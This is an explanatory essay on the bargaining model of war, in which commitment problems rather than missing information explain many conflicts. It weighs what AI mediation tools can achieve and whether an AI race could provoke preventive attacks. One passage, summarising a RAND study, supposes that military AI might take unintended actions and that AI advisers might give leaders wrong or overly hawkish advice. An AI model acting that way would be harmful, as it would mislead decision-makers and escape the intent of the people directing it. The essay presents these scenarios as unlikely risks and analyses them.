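# Commitment problems between states and the limits of AI negotiation tools

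## Why do states fight when a deal would leave both better off?

The bargaining model of war is a theory in political science that explains war between states as a failed negotiation. War kills people and destroys wealth, so two states that fight would both have done better to agree beforehand on roughly the outcome that the fighting would produce. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the theory its standard form and argued that rational states fail to reach such a deal for essentially two reasons. They may hold private information about their strength or their willingness to fight, and have reasons to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal that both would prefer to war, which is called a commitment problem.

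This distinction is the basis of a sceptical argument about AI negotiation tools, which are AI systems that analyse positions, search for compromises, mediate or share information between parties. The argument is that these tools might help states that misjudge each other, but would do little for states that understand each other perfectly and still cannot trust each other's promises. Fast progress in AI might even make promises harder to trust.

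Scholars once explained a war by finding a motive for it, such as Germany's desire for status and empire or Saddam Hussein's desire for territory and prestige. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) describes how bargaining theory displaced that approach and is now taught in widely used textbooks. Lake co-wrote one of those textbooks and admits he was an early convert to the theory. One problem with the older approach was that motives for war are more common than wars. Most pairs of states never fight, including some with real conflicts of interest, so a conflict of interest cannot by itself explain a war.

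### The bargaining range

Fearon argues that two familiar explanations do not solve the puzzle. One is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could punish them for using force. Anarchy explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would fight when an agreement could bring the same result with smaller losses. The other is that each side expects to gain more from the war than it will lose. Even then, both would gain more by agreeing to the war's expected outcome and avoiding the losses of fighting. A small model shows that such a settlement exists.

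Two states, A and B, dispute a territory with a total value of 1. Call A's share x, so that B's share is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both greater than zero. A's expected value for war is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which comes to p − cA. B's is 1 − p − cB. A prefers a peaceful share x to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers the same division to war if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to x being less than p + cB. So both states prefer peace at any division where

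p − cA < x < p + cB

The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of fighting, so it cannot be empty as long as war costs something. These costs are measured relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have a large cA and cB even if a war between them would do little damage.

Fearon gives the example of two players, A and B, who can either divide $100 however they agree or each pay $20 to fight, with a 50 percent chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Neither should accept less than $30, but both do better with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 than by fighting. If A were stronger and had an 80 percent chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to A and nothing to B, and the acceptable splits would be those that give A between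 $60 and $100. This range favours A more but is as wide as before, so greater power entitles a state to a better deal without giving it a reason to fight for one.

### What the model assumes

Fearon needed three assumptions about the dispute, none of which he thought particularly strong. First, there is a true probability that each side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, leaders consider half the territory for certain at least as good as a coin toss for all of it. A leader who always preferred the coin toss would eventually lose the state, though Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been such a leader. Third, the states can divide the disputed thing as finely as they like.

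The model's bigger simplification is to treat each state as a single rational actor that enjoys the gains of war and suffers its costs. In practice, leaders make the decisions, and other people may do the suffering. Fearon set such leaders aside, though he believed them to be "very important empirically". In the $100 example, if both leaders escaped the $20 cost entirely, each would value war at $50, and an even split would be the only deal acceptable to both. If victory also brought the winning leader fame or a longer hold on office worth another $20, each would value war at $60, and no division of $100 could satisfy both.

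Jackson and Morelli (2007) model this gap in *Political Bias and War*. They define a leader's political bias as the share of a war's gains that the leader would enjoy, divided by the share of the country's wealth that the leader has at risk. A leader with a ratio of 1 weighs war as the whole country would, and two such leaders can always find a payment that avoids war if something enforces the treaty. With enough bias on one or both sides, no payment works, even if both leaders know each other's strength exactly. Moderate bias can be enough to make a leader want war. If two equally rich countries have even odds of winning, and a war would cost each a tenth of its wealth and let the winner seize four tenths of the loser's, then by Jackson and Morelli's formula any leader with a ratio above 1.5 would want that war unless the other side paid to prevent it. The ratio can also fall below 1, as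 with an elected leader who expects a lost war to end their career.

The model also leaves out irrational leaders, and Lake and Wan describe doubts about rationality as the theory's major challenge. The model still holds as an account of why states might fight even without leaders' greed or bad judgement. But some wars have causes that neither better information nor more credible promises would remove.

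### Private information and the reasons to hide it

The most obvious reason rational states fail to reach a deal is that they disagree about who would win a war. If each player in the $100 example is sure of victory, each values fighting at $100 − $20 = $80, and no split gives both of them $80. States can miss a deal this way when they have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. This kind of information failure is the best-studied explanation in the field.

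Fearon insisted on the second half of that definition. Two rational states with the same facts should make the same estimate of who would win, so a disagreement must come from facts that only one of them has. (Analysts can also read the same facts differently because war is complicated, but that error has a separate cause, the limits of human reasoning.) Rational leaders would also realise that the other side knows things they do not. Both could gain by sharing what they know, since an agreed estimate would help them find deals that both prefer to fighting. A lack of information therefore cannot be the whole cause of a war, and the cause must also include "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure".

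The obstacle is that each state wants to avoid war but also wants a good deal. A variant of the $100 example, not Fearon's own, shows how these aims conflict. Suppose A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight over. If A knew B's costs, it would demand the most B would accept, and there would be no war. But A cannot tell whether fighting would cost B $20 or only $5. If B's costs are $20, B will let A have up to $70. If they are $5, B values war at $45 and will let A have no more than $55. A demand for $55 guarantees peace. A demand for $70 brings A $70 if B's costs are high, and otherwise a war worth $30 to A. The larger demand brings A more on average whenever A puts the chance of high costs above 62.5 percent, so a rational A may accept a risk of war of more than one in three.

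Asking B about its costs would not help. B wants A to believe they are $5, whatever they really are, because A would then demand $55 instead of $70. A knows this and ignores the answer. Fearon proved more generally that if making a statement has no direct effect on either side's payoff, it changes neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war, so long as A does not pick its demands at random.

This problem recurred in European diplomacy in July 1914. Fearon recounts how Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate Austro-Hungarian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary, Jagow, had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A Russia that intended to back down would have issued the same warning. The German chancellor, Bethmann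 Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how firmly he supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for anyone to retreat.

States can make their words more believable by taking on a burden or risk, for instance by mobilising troops or signing an alliance. The burden or risk must be one that a bluffing state would be unwilling to accept. Unfortunately, steps that create a real danger of war easily meet this condition, so a state may rationally risk a war it does not want in order to prove that it would fight one.

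A state sometimes cannot safely reveal information that would strengthen its bargaining position. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked immediately. Japan's estimate was better informed. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that had seen little fighting. Almost all historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have compromised over Korea and Manchuria if Russia had been willing to. Russia made no real concessions in the proposals that the two governments exchanged in 1903, because it believed that Japan was weaker and would settle for less.

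Japan could not simply tell Russia how good its forces were, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it. To be convincing, Japan would have had to explain how it planned to win, and it would then have lost much of the benefit of surprise. Lake and Wan give battle plans as their standard example of this difficulty. Seeing the plans might persuade the likely loser to concede, but the plans lose their military value once the enemy has seen them.

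The case of 1904 may not be typical. If hidden strength were a frequent cause of war, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude that a stubborn opponent is stronger than they had thought. Fearon did not know of one clear instance, although leaders often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He suggested that disagreements about strength may come more from the difficulty of forecasting a complicated war than from secrets.

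Secrets about strength are nevertheless harder to bargain around than secrets about the costs of war. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay studied all possible negotiating procedures at once, using a result from economics that reduces any procedure to an equivalent one in which both sides report their secrets truthfully. If the states agree on p and only their costs are secret, a procedure with no risk of war exists. It can give A exactly p, which is more than the p − cA that A expects from war, and B also does better than by fighting, whatever the costs are. This division does not depend on what the states claim about their resolve. If the secret is strength, p itself is in doubt, and A's hidden strength changes what war is worth to B. Fey and Ramsay proved that in this case, when the costs of war are low enough, every procedure that leaves states free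 to walk away carries some risk of war, including even the most skilful mediation. Money from an outside country or organisation can remove that risk.

### Indivisible stakes

The model assumes that states can divide what they are disputing, so another possible explanation for war is that sometimes they can't. They then have only a few ways to settle the dispute, none of which both sides prefer to fighting. For example, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War was which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided.

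Fearon accepted the logic but found the explanation less compelling than the others. Most disputes between states have many parts, so a state that loses on one can gain on another. States can also pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where only two outcomes are possible, the parties could take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently have done to allocate construction contracts among families without an internal war. Nobody proposed that the candidates for the Spanish throne alternate every few years, but that was mainly because of convention and domestic politics, not because a throne can't be shared that way.

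In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. War over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, in which A wins with probability p, B wins with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize's value. The states' expected payoffs are p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d). If they drew lots with the same odds instead, both expected payoffs would rise, to p and 1 − p, and the prize would remain undivided.

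The difficulty is that the loser of the draw can still fight. Suppose the $100 is a single object and the two players toss a coin for it. Each expects $50 from the toss and only $30 from a fight, so both agree to toss. The loser must then choose between accepting nothing and starting a fight worth $30. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is worth little if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. The states lack a way to bind the loser. The studies of sacred and disputed territory that Powell reviews explain why people come to see a place as indivisible, but a lottery could still settle who gets an indivisible place if the loser were bound by the result.

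### Promises that nobody enforces

A commitment problem exists when both sides prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because at least one of them would later have an incentive to break it. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, and would probably keep the agreement if the town had an effective sheriff. Without one, neither can credibly promise not to shoot when the other turns around.

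The gunslingers distrust each other because each knows exactly what the other wants and how well he shoots. Knowing that they will meet again tomorrow does not help. People who deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate because they can punish a cheat the next time, but a gunslinger killed by a shot in the back cannot retaliate.

States come closest to this position when striking first brings a large military advantage, which can lead one of them to start a preemptive war to gain that advantage. Fearon doubted that this advantage alone often causes war. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of deals that states can rely on, and so make other causes of war more dangerous. He considered another commitment problem more common,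 in which a declining state attacks now because nothing would hold its rival to today's promises once the rival became stronger.

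## Why would better information leave a commitment problem unsolved?

In Fearon's model of preventive war, neither state has private information. Both know how strong they are, how their strength will change and how much damage a war would do to each of them. They fight even though they know of peaceful deals that both would prefer to war.

The model extends the bargaining game to infinitely many periods. In each period, A demands a share x of the territory, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner takes the whole territory for good. Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. A's chance of winning a war is p1 in the first period, then rises to p2 in the second and stays there.

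Suppose δ is 0.9, p1 is 0.3, p2 is 0.7, and war costs each side 1. Holding the whole territory forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10. War in the first period is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to A and 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to B. A permanent 30/70 split would give them 3 and 7, so both would prefer it to war.

A would not stick to the split. From the second period on, war is worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to B, so B will accept as little as 0.2 of the territory per period, and A will demand the other 0.8. B can foresee this. The most A can offer in the first period is the whole territory, which is worth 1 to B. B's later shares are worth 2 at the start of the second period, or 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in the first. Waiting therefore gives B at most 2.8, while attacking now gives it 6, so B attacks.

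The general rule compares the same two amounts. War now gives B (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB. Waiting gives B at most 1 + δ(1 − x2)/(1 − δ), where x2 = p2 + cB(1 − δ) is what A will demand once it is stronger. The first amount is larger, and B attacks, whenever

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

In the example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01.

B has judged its situation correctly. Fearon points out that the war happens partly because the two states agree about their relative power. If B had wrongly expected A's chances to stay at 30 percent, it would have accepted A's first demand, and one period later it would have been too weak to gain by fighting. In that case, an adviser who corrected B's forecast before it accepted the demand would have caused the war.

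B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon sees this fear in Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914, when Russia's army was growing. A stronger Russia might never have invaded, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary's stability at home. Russia would have had good reason to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack. In Fearon's view, such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

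### How large a power shift is too large?

Powell worked out a more general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let MA(t) be what A can secure for itself by fighting in period t, let MB(t) be the same for B, and let V be the total value of what they are dividing. Bargaining fails if

δMA(t+1) − MA(t) > V − [MA(t) + MB(t)]

The left side measures the power shift over one period, and the right side is the surplus that peace saves. In the example, A's value for war rises from 2 to 6, so the left side is 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4. The surplus is 10 − (2 + 6) = 2. The shift is larger than the surplus, so B fights.

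The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.7 in eight equal steps, the left side of Powell's condition would never exceed 0.25, and the surplus would still be 2. The condition would not hold at any step, so a peaceful arrangement would be possible in principle.

Peace would not be guaranteed, however. With these numbers, a single lasting rise leads to war under Powell's condition only if p2 is above about 0.54, but a p2 of 0.35 is enough under Fearon's rule. The thresholds differ because Powell and Fearon divide the surplus differently. Powell calculates what A could credibly leave to B if A kept only what it could win by fighting. In Fearon's game, A makes every demand because it is the rising state, so it takes the whole surplus each time and B has less reason to wait. Even the first of the eight steps, from 0.30 to 0.35, then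 makes waiting worth at most 5.95 to B, slightly less than the 6 it expects from war.

Preemptive war follows a similar rule. Let pf be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and ps its chance if B does. A will leave B alone only if A's share is at least pf − cA, and B will leave A alone only if A's share is at most ps + cB. No division satisfies both when

pf − ps > cA + cB

In the $100 example, fighting costs each player $20. If whoever attacks first wins 75 percent of the time, attacking first is worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either player, and no split of the $100 gives both players that much. Powell treats this as another power shift, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

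A concession can also shift power by itself. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and Fearon says a main reason was that they did not trust him to stop there. The islands would have put him in a better position to demand more.

Fully informed states can go to war even without a power shift. Powell shows that if deterring an attack costs more in the long run than fighting, a state may choose to fight so that it can stop paying for deterrence. President Eisenhower considered this choice in 1953. He seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

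### What AI negotiation tools offer

Most proposals for AI in diplomacy concern information and the search for deals. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. Fragmented information and the number and complexity of the parties put the most pressure on the mediators. The report suggests using AI to synthesise information, translate, explore scenarios and monitor signed agreements. It would leave political judgement and building trust to people.

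The same Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), tested a tool of this kind on the war in Ukraine. For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, its researchers gave a language model the texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks, then asked it to draft three deals. All three included an immediate ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal. The minimal version had no security guarantees or international monitoring. The moderate one added a buffer zone, monitoring and a nonaggression pact, and required Ukraine to be neutral. The most ambitious included a mutual defence pact between Russia and Ukraine.

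These nonaggression pacts face the commitment problem. According to CSIS, Ukraine worries that Russia would use a ceasefire to rearm and then attack from a better position. In a nonaggression pact, Russia would promise not to do this, but Ukraine doesn't trust Russia. CSIS concluded that a lasting peace would depend on outside guarantees and enforcement, and found that the model's drafts gave little detail about either. A newer model could write those clauses in full, but some government would still have to be willing to carry them out.

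*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a more ambitious design. Each party tells an AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral AI mediator. Both sides can give the mediator secret information, which it can use to search for a deal without passing it on. This would ease one difficulty Japan faced in 1904, when it could not prove its strength without revealing its plans. Forethought accepts that parties would still sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and that high-stakes use would need better security than is available today. It also sketches tools for monitoring whether parties keep their agreements, which is a separate problem from finding a deal.

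### The sceptical inference

The sceptical argument applies the model of preventive war to AI negotiation tools, which help parties learn about each other and find settlements that both prefer to war. In the worked example, A and B already know everything about each other, and both can see the 30/70 split. Even a perfect mediator could tell them nothing new, so B would still attack.

Fearon and Powell showed that rational states with complete information can fight when power shifts fast enough relative to the costs of war, but not that most wars start this way or that information is useless wherever a commitment problem exists. Fearon thought that private information could make commitment problems worse, and that the outbreak of war in 1914 probably involved both. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back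 down over Serbia. If a tool had convinced them that Russia would fight, they might have held back, even though Russia's promises would have been no more credible.

A good search for deals might also find ways to change the power shift itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit some of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. European powers once had a similar practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain too. An AI tool could propose such a trade or a slower shift in power, but this would help only if the rising state could not easily reverse the arrangement later.

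Few scholars have explicitly applied the argument to AI negotiation tools. Fearon probably comes closest in *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, a talk at a 2020 workshop for AI researchers. He distinguished two problems, reaching a good outcome under given rules and designing better rules. He thought it fairly clear how AI could help with the first, but less clear how it could help with the second. The talk's abstract does not mention war, but a state facing a preventive attack has the second problem. The rules of the worked example allow no peaceful outcome, so the states would need a way to change them, such as an enforcer or a limit on A's growth.

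### Evidence from the laboratory

Information failures and commitment problems usually occur together in real disputes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes, but experiments can separate them. In Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), a commitment problem sharply increased how often participants fought. When power was shifting, the rate of fighting did not differ significantly between games with and without private information. This fits the sceptical argument well, though it does not show whether private information would matter when power is stable.

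In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the commitment problem with 230 students in Nanjing. Each game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. A rising player made the offers, and a declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens. Each side lost 5 tokens by fighting. In the basic version, the declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage and 30 percent in the second. Fighting in the first stage was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, more than the 10 the rising player could hand over in that stage.

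The researchers then tested two changes separately. In one version, they lowered the declining player's chance of winning the first stage to 70 percent, which reduced the value of fighting to 9 tokens and made a sufficient offer possible. In the other, they kept the original odds but made the rising player's promise for the second stage binding.

| Version of the game | Theoretical prediction | Games with a first-stage war |
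|---|---|---|
| Large power shift, no binding promise | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller power shift | Peace | 41.0% |
| Large power shift, binding promise | Peace | 44.3% |

Both changes reduced war, but by much less than the theory predicts, partly because rising players often failed to use their power to commit. In 42.2 percent of cases they promised fewer than 11 tokens in total, and declining players attacked 59.8 percent of the time after such offers. Even when the promise was large enough, declining players attacked 31.8 percent of the time.

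Two other results from the experiment bear on AI mediation. In the versions without binding promises, the rising player announced a plan for the second stage. These announcements had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought, presumably because they weren't binding. But when Abbink and colleagues let the players exchange messages freely for two minutes before each game, preventive wars became less common. On a strict reading of the theory, talking should not have helped, because the players had no hidden strength to reveal and still couldn't bind themselves. A mediator may therefore do some good even when the problem is one of commitment. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to governments, since the players were students playing for an average of about $10.

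### Evidence from wars

Uncertainty might explain why a long war began, but it is a poor explanation for why the war continues after many years, because fighting reveals a lot about both sides. Powell cites Fearon's 2004 study of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Seventy of them lasted at least five years, and 39 at least ten. Fearon argued that after a few years, the two sides usually understand each other's abilities, tactics and resolve.

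Wars between states are usually shorter. Powell counts 78 between 1816 and 1985. They lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. This makes the argument from duration weaker for the wars that AI diplomacy would most need to prevent.

Powell also draws evidence from the start of the Second World War. In the standard information models, a state that knows what its opponent will accept always prefers to concede it, because fighting would leave it worse off. Britain made concessions to Germany during the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became more certain of his aims, and this made it less willing to accommodate them and readier to fight, which the models don't predict. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's territorial ambitions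 in the east that "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

Germany was also uncertain about Britain. Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for 26 August 1939, then cancelled it within four hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On 31 August he still expected Britain and France to stay out. Powell doubts that Hitler would have forced the crisis that year if he had known they would fight. But Germany attacked Britain in the summer of 1940, when there was little doubt about Britain's resolve, and Powell concludes that better information would have changed the timing of the war rather than prevented it. This is a judgement about events that never happened, and it is stronger evidence against poor information as the cause of the war than for a commitment problem, since Hitler may have wanted more than any settlement could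 give him.

Some evidence suggests that information reduces conflict. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be involved in militarised disputes with high casualties. Satellites let states see more of each other's forces, which should reduce misjudgement. However, they also make surprise attacks harder, which may reduce the advantage of striking first, so the finding could partly reflect a weaker commitment problem. States that can afford satellites also differ from other states in ways that might affect how often they fight.

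Even if transparency does have this benefit, governments may not let it last. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) modelled states that begin with no private information about their military strength. They found that these states may create uncertainty on purpose, for instance by arming unpredictably and keeping budgets and weapons programmes secret. A government that expected AI to give its rivals better estimates of its strength could do the same, which would make the estimates less reliable.

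## Could advances in AI make commitment problems worse?

Advanced AI might cause an unusually large and fast power shift. If only one of two rival states developed superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field), it might gain far better weapons and a far larger economy. That state could then reopen every settlement between them, so its rival would have a reason to act before the superintelligence existed.

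The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. States usually have reason to keep their treaties because they can lose trade, allies and reputation by breaking them. Those losses would matter little to a state that could dictate terms to everyone. In the worked example, if A's chance of winning rose to 1 instead of 0.7, B would keep nothing after the first period, so waiting would be worth at most 1 to B. Attacking would be worth 7 minus the cost of war. B would therefore attack unless war cost it at least 6, which is more than half the value of holding the whole territory forever.

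### The case that rivals would attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They claim that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). A threatened state might hack the rival's training runs or physically damage its data centres. The three writers call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in it, and they want governments to make it more stable, since a state that expects sabotage has less reason to race.

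Advances in AI give rival states two things to fear. A state could use a superintelligence to dominate the others, or it could lose control of one and endanger everybody. Only the first fear is a commitment problem. Even a credible promise of restraint would not address the second, because the danger would come from the AI rather than from the government that made the promise.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) breaks the argument into three claims, assuming the United States is ahead. The first, which Delaney considers 70 percent likely, is that China would expect to lose its government or its status as a great power if only the United States had superintelligence. The second is that China would then respond with attacks that delayed American AI development by at least six months, and the third is that the United States would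 back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives each of the last two a 60 percent chance if the claims before it hold, which makes the chance of all three about 25 percent.

Multiplying the same numbers gives a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Some of these cases would end in war, but in others the United States might carry on in better protected data centres.

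Delaney's second claim depends largely on trust. The United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything it could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive strategic advantage. China's possible responses range from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables, to missile strikes and even nuclear detonations high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. Delaney thinks the milder steps are much more likely, and that starting with them would leave time to negotiate. In Fearon's model of preventive war, B fights A for the whole territory. Most of these responses would instead attack the source of A's growing power, which is easier to attempt but could still escalate.

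Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses game theory to reach a similar result. It starts with a simple game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, no matter what the other does. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, could make cooperation possible again. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigns to the two countries, so they explain how sabotage could be rational, but not how likely it is.

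### The case that war is unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assumed continued rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They built a framework of the variables that shape pressure for preventive attack, applied it to AGI, and examined three scenarios in which the pressure might lead to war. They found that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

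The bargaining model suggests an explanation for the second finding, even though the state with the monopoly is ahead. The leader's advantage lasts only until its rival also has AGI, so the leader is the declining state and cannot rely on its rival's promises. It is also as strong as it will ever be, and may expect to win with few losses. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would be in a worse position to fight, because it would have to attack a strong opponent over a danger that might never arise.

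Whether advances in AI make commitment problems worse depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI summarized the study's answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a similar pattern in exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought that being the first to have AGI would bring an advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

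Burdette also worked with RAND colleagues Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak on *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Preventive war is only one of the six, according to RAND's summary. AI could also give a state new opportunities for aggression, make war look cheaper, or cause social upheaval that leaders try to deflect by attacking another country. Military AI might take unintended actions, and AI advisers might give leaders wrong or overly hawkish advice. The four researchers consider all of these unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures reduce the risk further.

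These conclusions carry some weight, but Burdette contributed to both studies, so their estimates are not independent. The restraints the studies rely on also developed in a world where no state could disarm another nuclear power. If AI changed that, past restraint would be a poor guide. Whether the mechanism would operate depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be, whether the other side could catch up, whether it would see the danger in time, and whether an attack would remove that danger.

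### How decisive would a lead in AI be?

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that AI would let any state dominate a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares an intense conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that cares more about the outcome can outbid one with a much stronger army.

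AI could change this only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could also use decoys to make it harder. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a rival could smuggle a small bomb into the country or send one into a port on an underwater drone.

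FAI, an American think tank, disagrees in its commentary *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). It points out that military planners have long considered nuclear attacks designed to cripple an opponent's ability to retaliate. Fearon's argument seems stronger to the extent that a leader would want near certainty before trying such a strike, but the potential victim does not need certainty to fear it. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of a disarming strike could prompt a preventive attack even if the strike were technically infeasible.

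Fearon's argument also covers fewer cases than it may appear to. He accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital. Promises about such places could still lose credibility. Taiwan is a particular concern because it is already disputed and produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

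### Could the other side catch up?

A lead in AI could grow quickly if AI systems took over AI research, because each generation would help build the next. Rendall and colleagues think this process may already be in its early stages, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. They cite a projection by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that continued scaling would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

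Military power would probably change more slowly than AI models do. Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would have to make the new products. Fearon adds that armed forces would face thousands of decisions about how to produce and use a new weapon. Powell's condition depends on how fast a state's prospects in war improve, and rapid progress on AI tests can overstate that speed.

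The size of the gap between the United States and China matters more than which country reaches superintelligence first. Delaney notes that getting there a week earlier would not bring supremacy. China has less computing power, which might prevent it from competing even with the same models. But if it can keep stealing the weights of American models (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), a large gap may never open.

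Mazarr describes American officials and AI leaders as confident that they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts foresee a gradual contest rather than a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. In their view, using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and open models have long-term advantages despite being less powerful. These beliefs give China little reason to attack now.

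Catching up quickly reassures the state that is behind, but it also shortens the leader's monopoly. Burdette and Demelash's findings suggest that a threatened monopoly may be the more dangerous situation.

### Would the other side see it coming, and could it stop it?

Rendall and colleagues suggest that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war. Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely and thinks American companies' security is probably too weak to prevent this. But observing a research programme is easier than predicting what it will lead to. Delaney also says that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can grow into superintelligence. If the sceptics in China are wrong, the country might notice the power shift only after it had happened.

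The United States has meanwhile given rivals some reason to worry. In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Import AI describes a dilemma for people who work on AI policy, since telling leaders how powerful AI may become could also make a preventive attack more likely. An AI tool that improved leaders' forecasts would pose the same dilemma.

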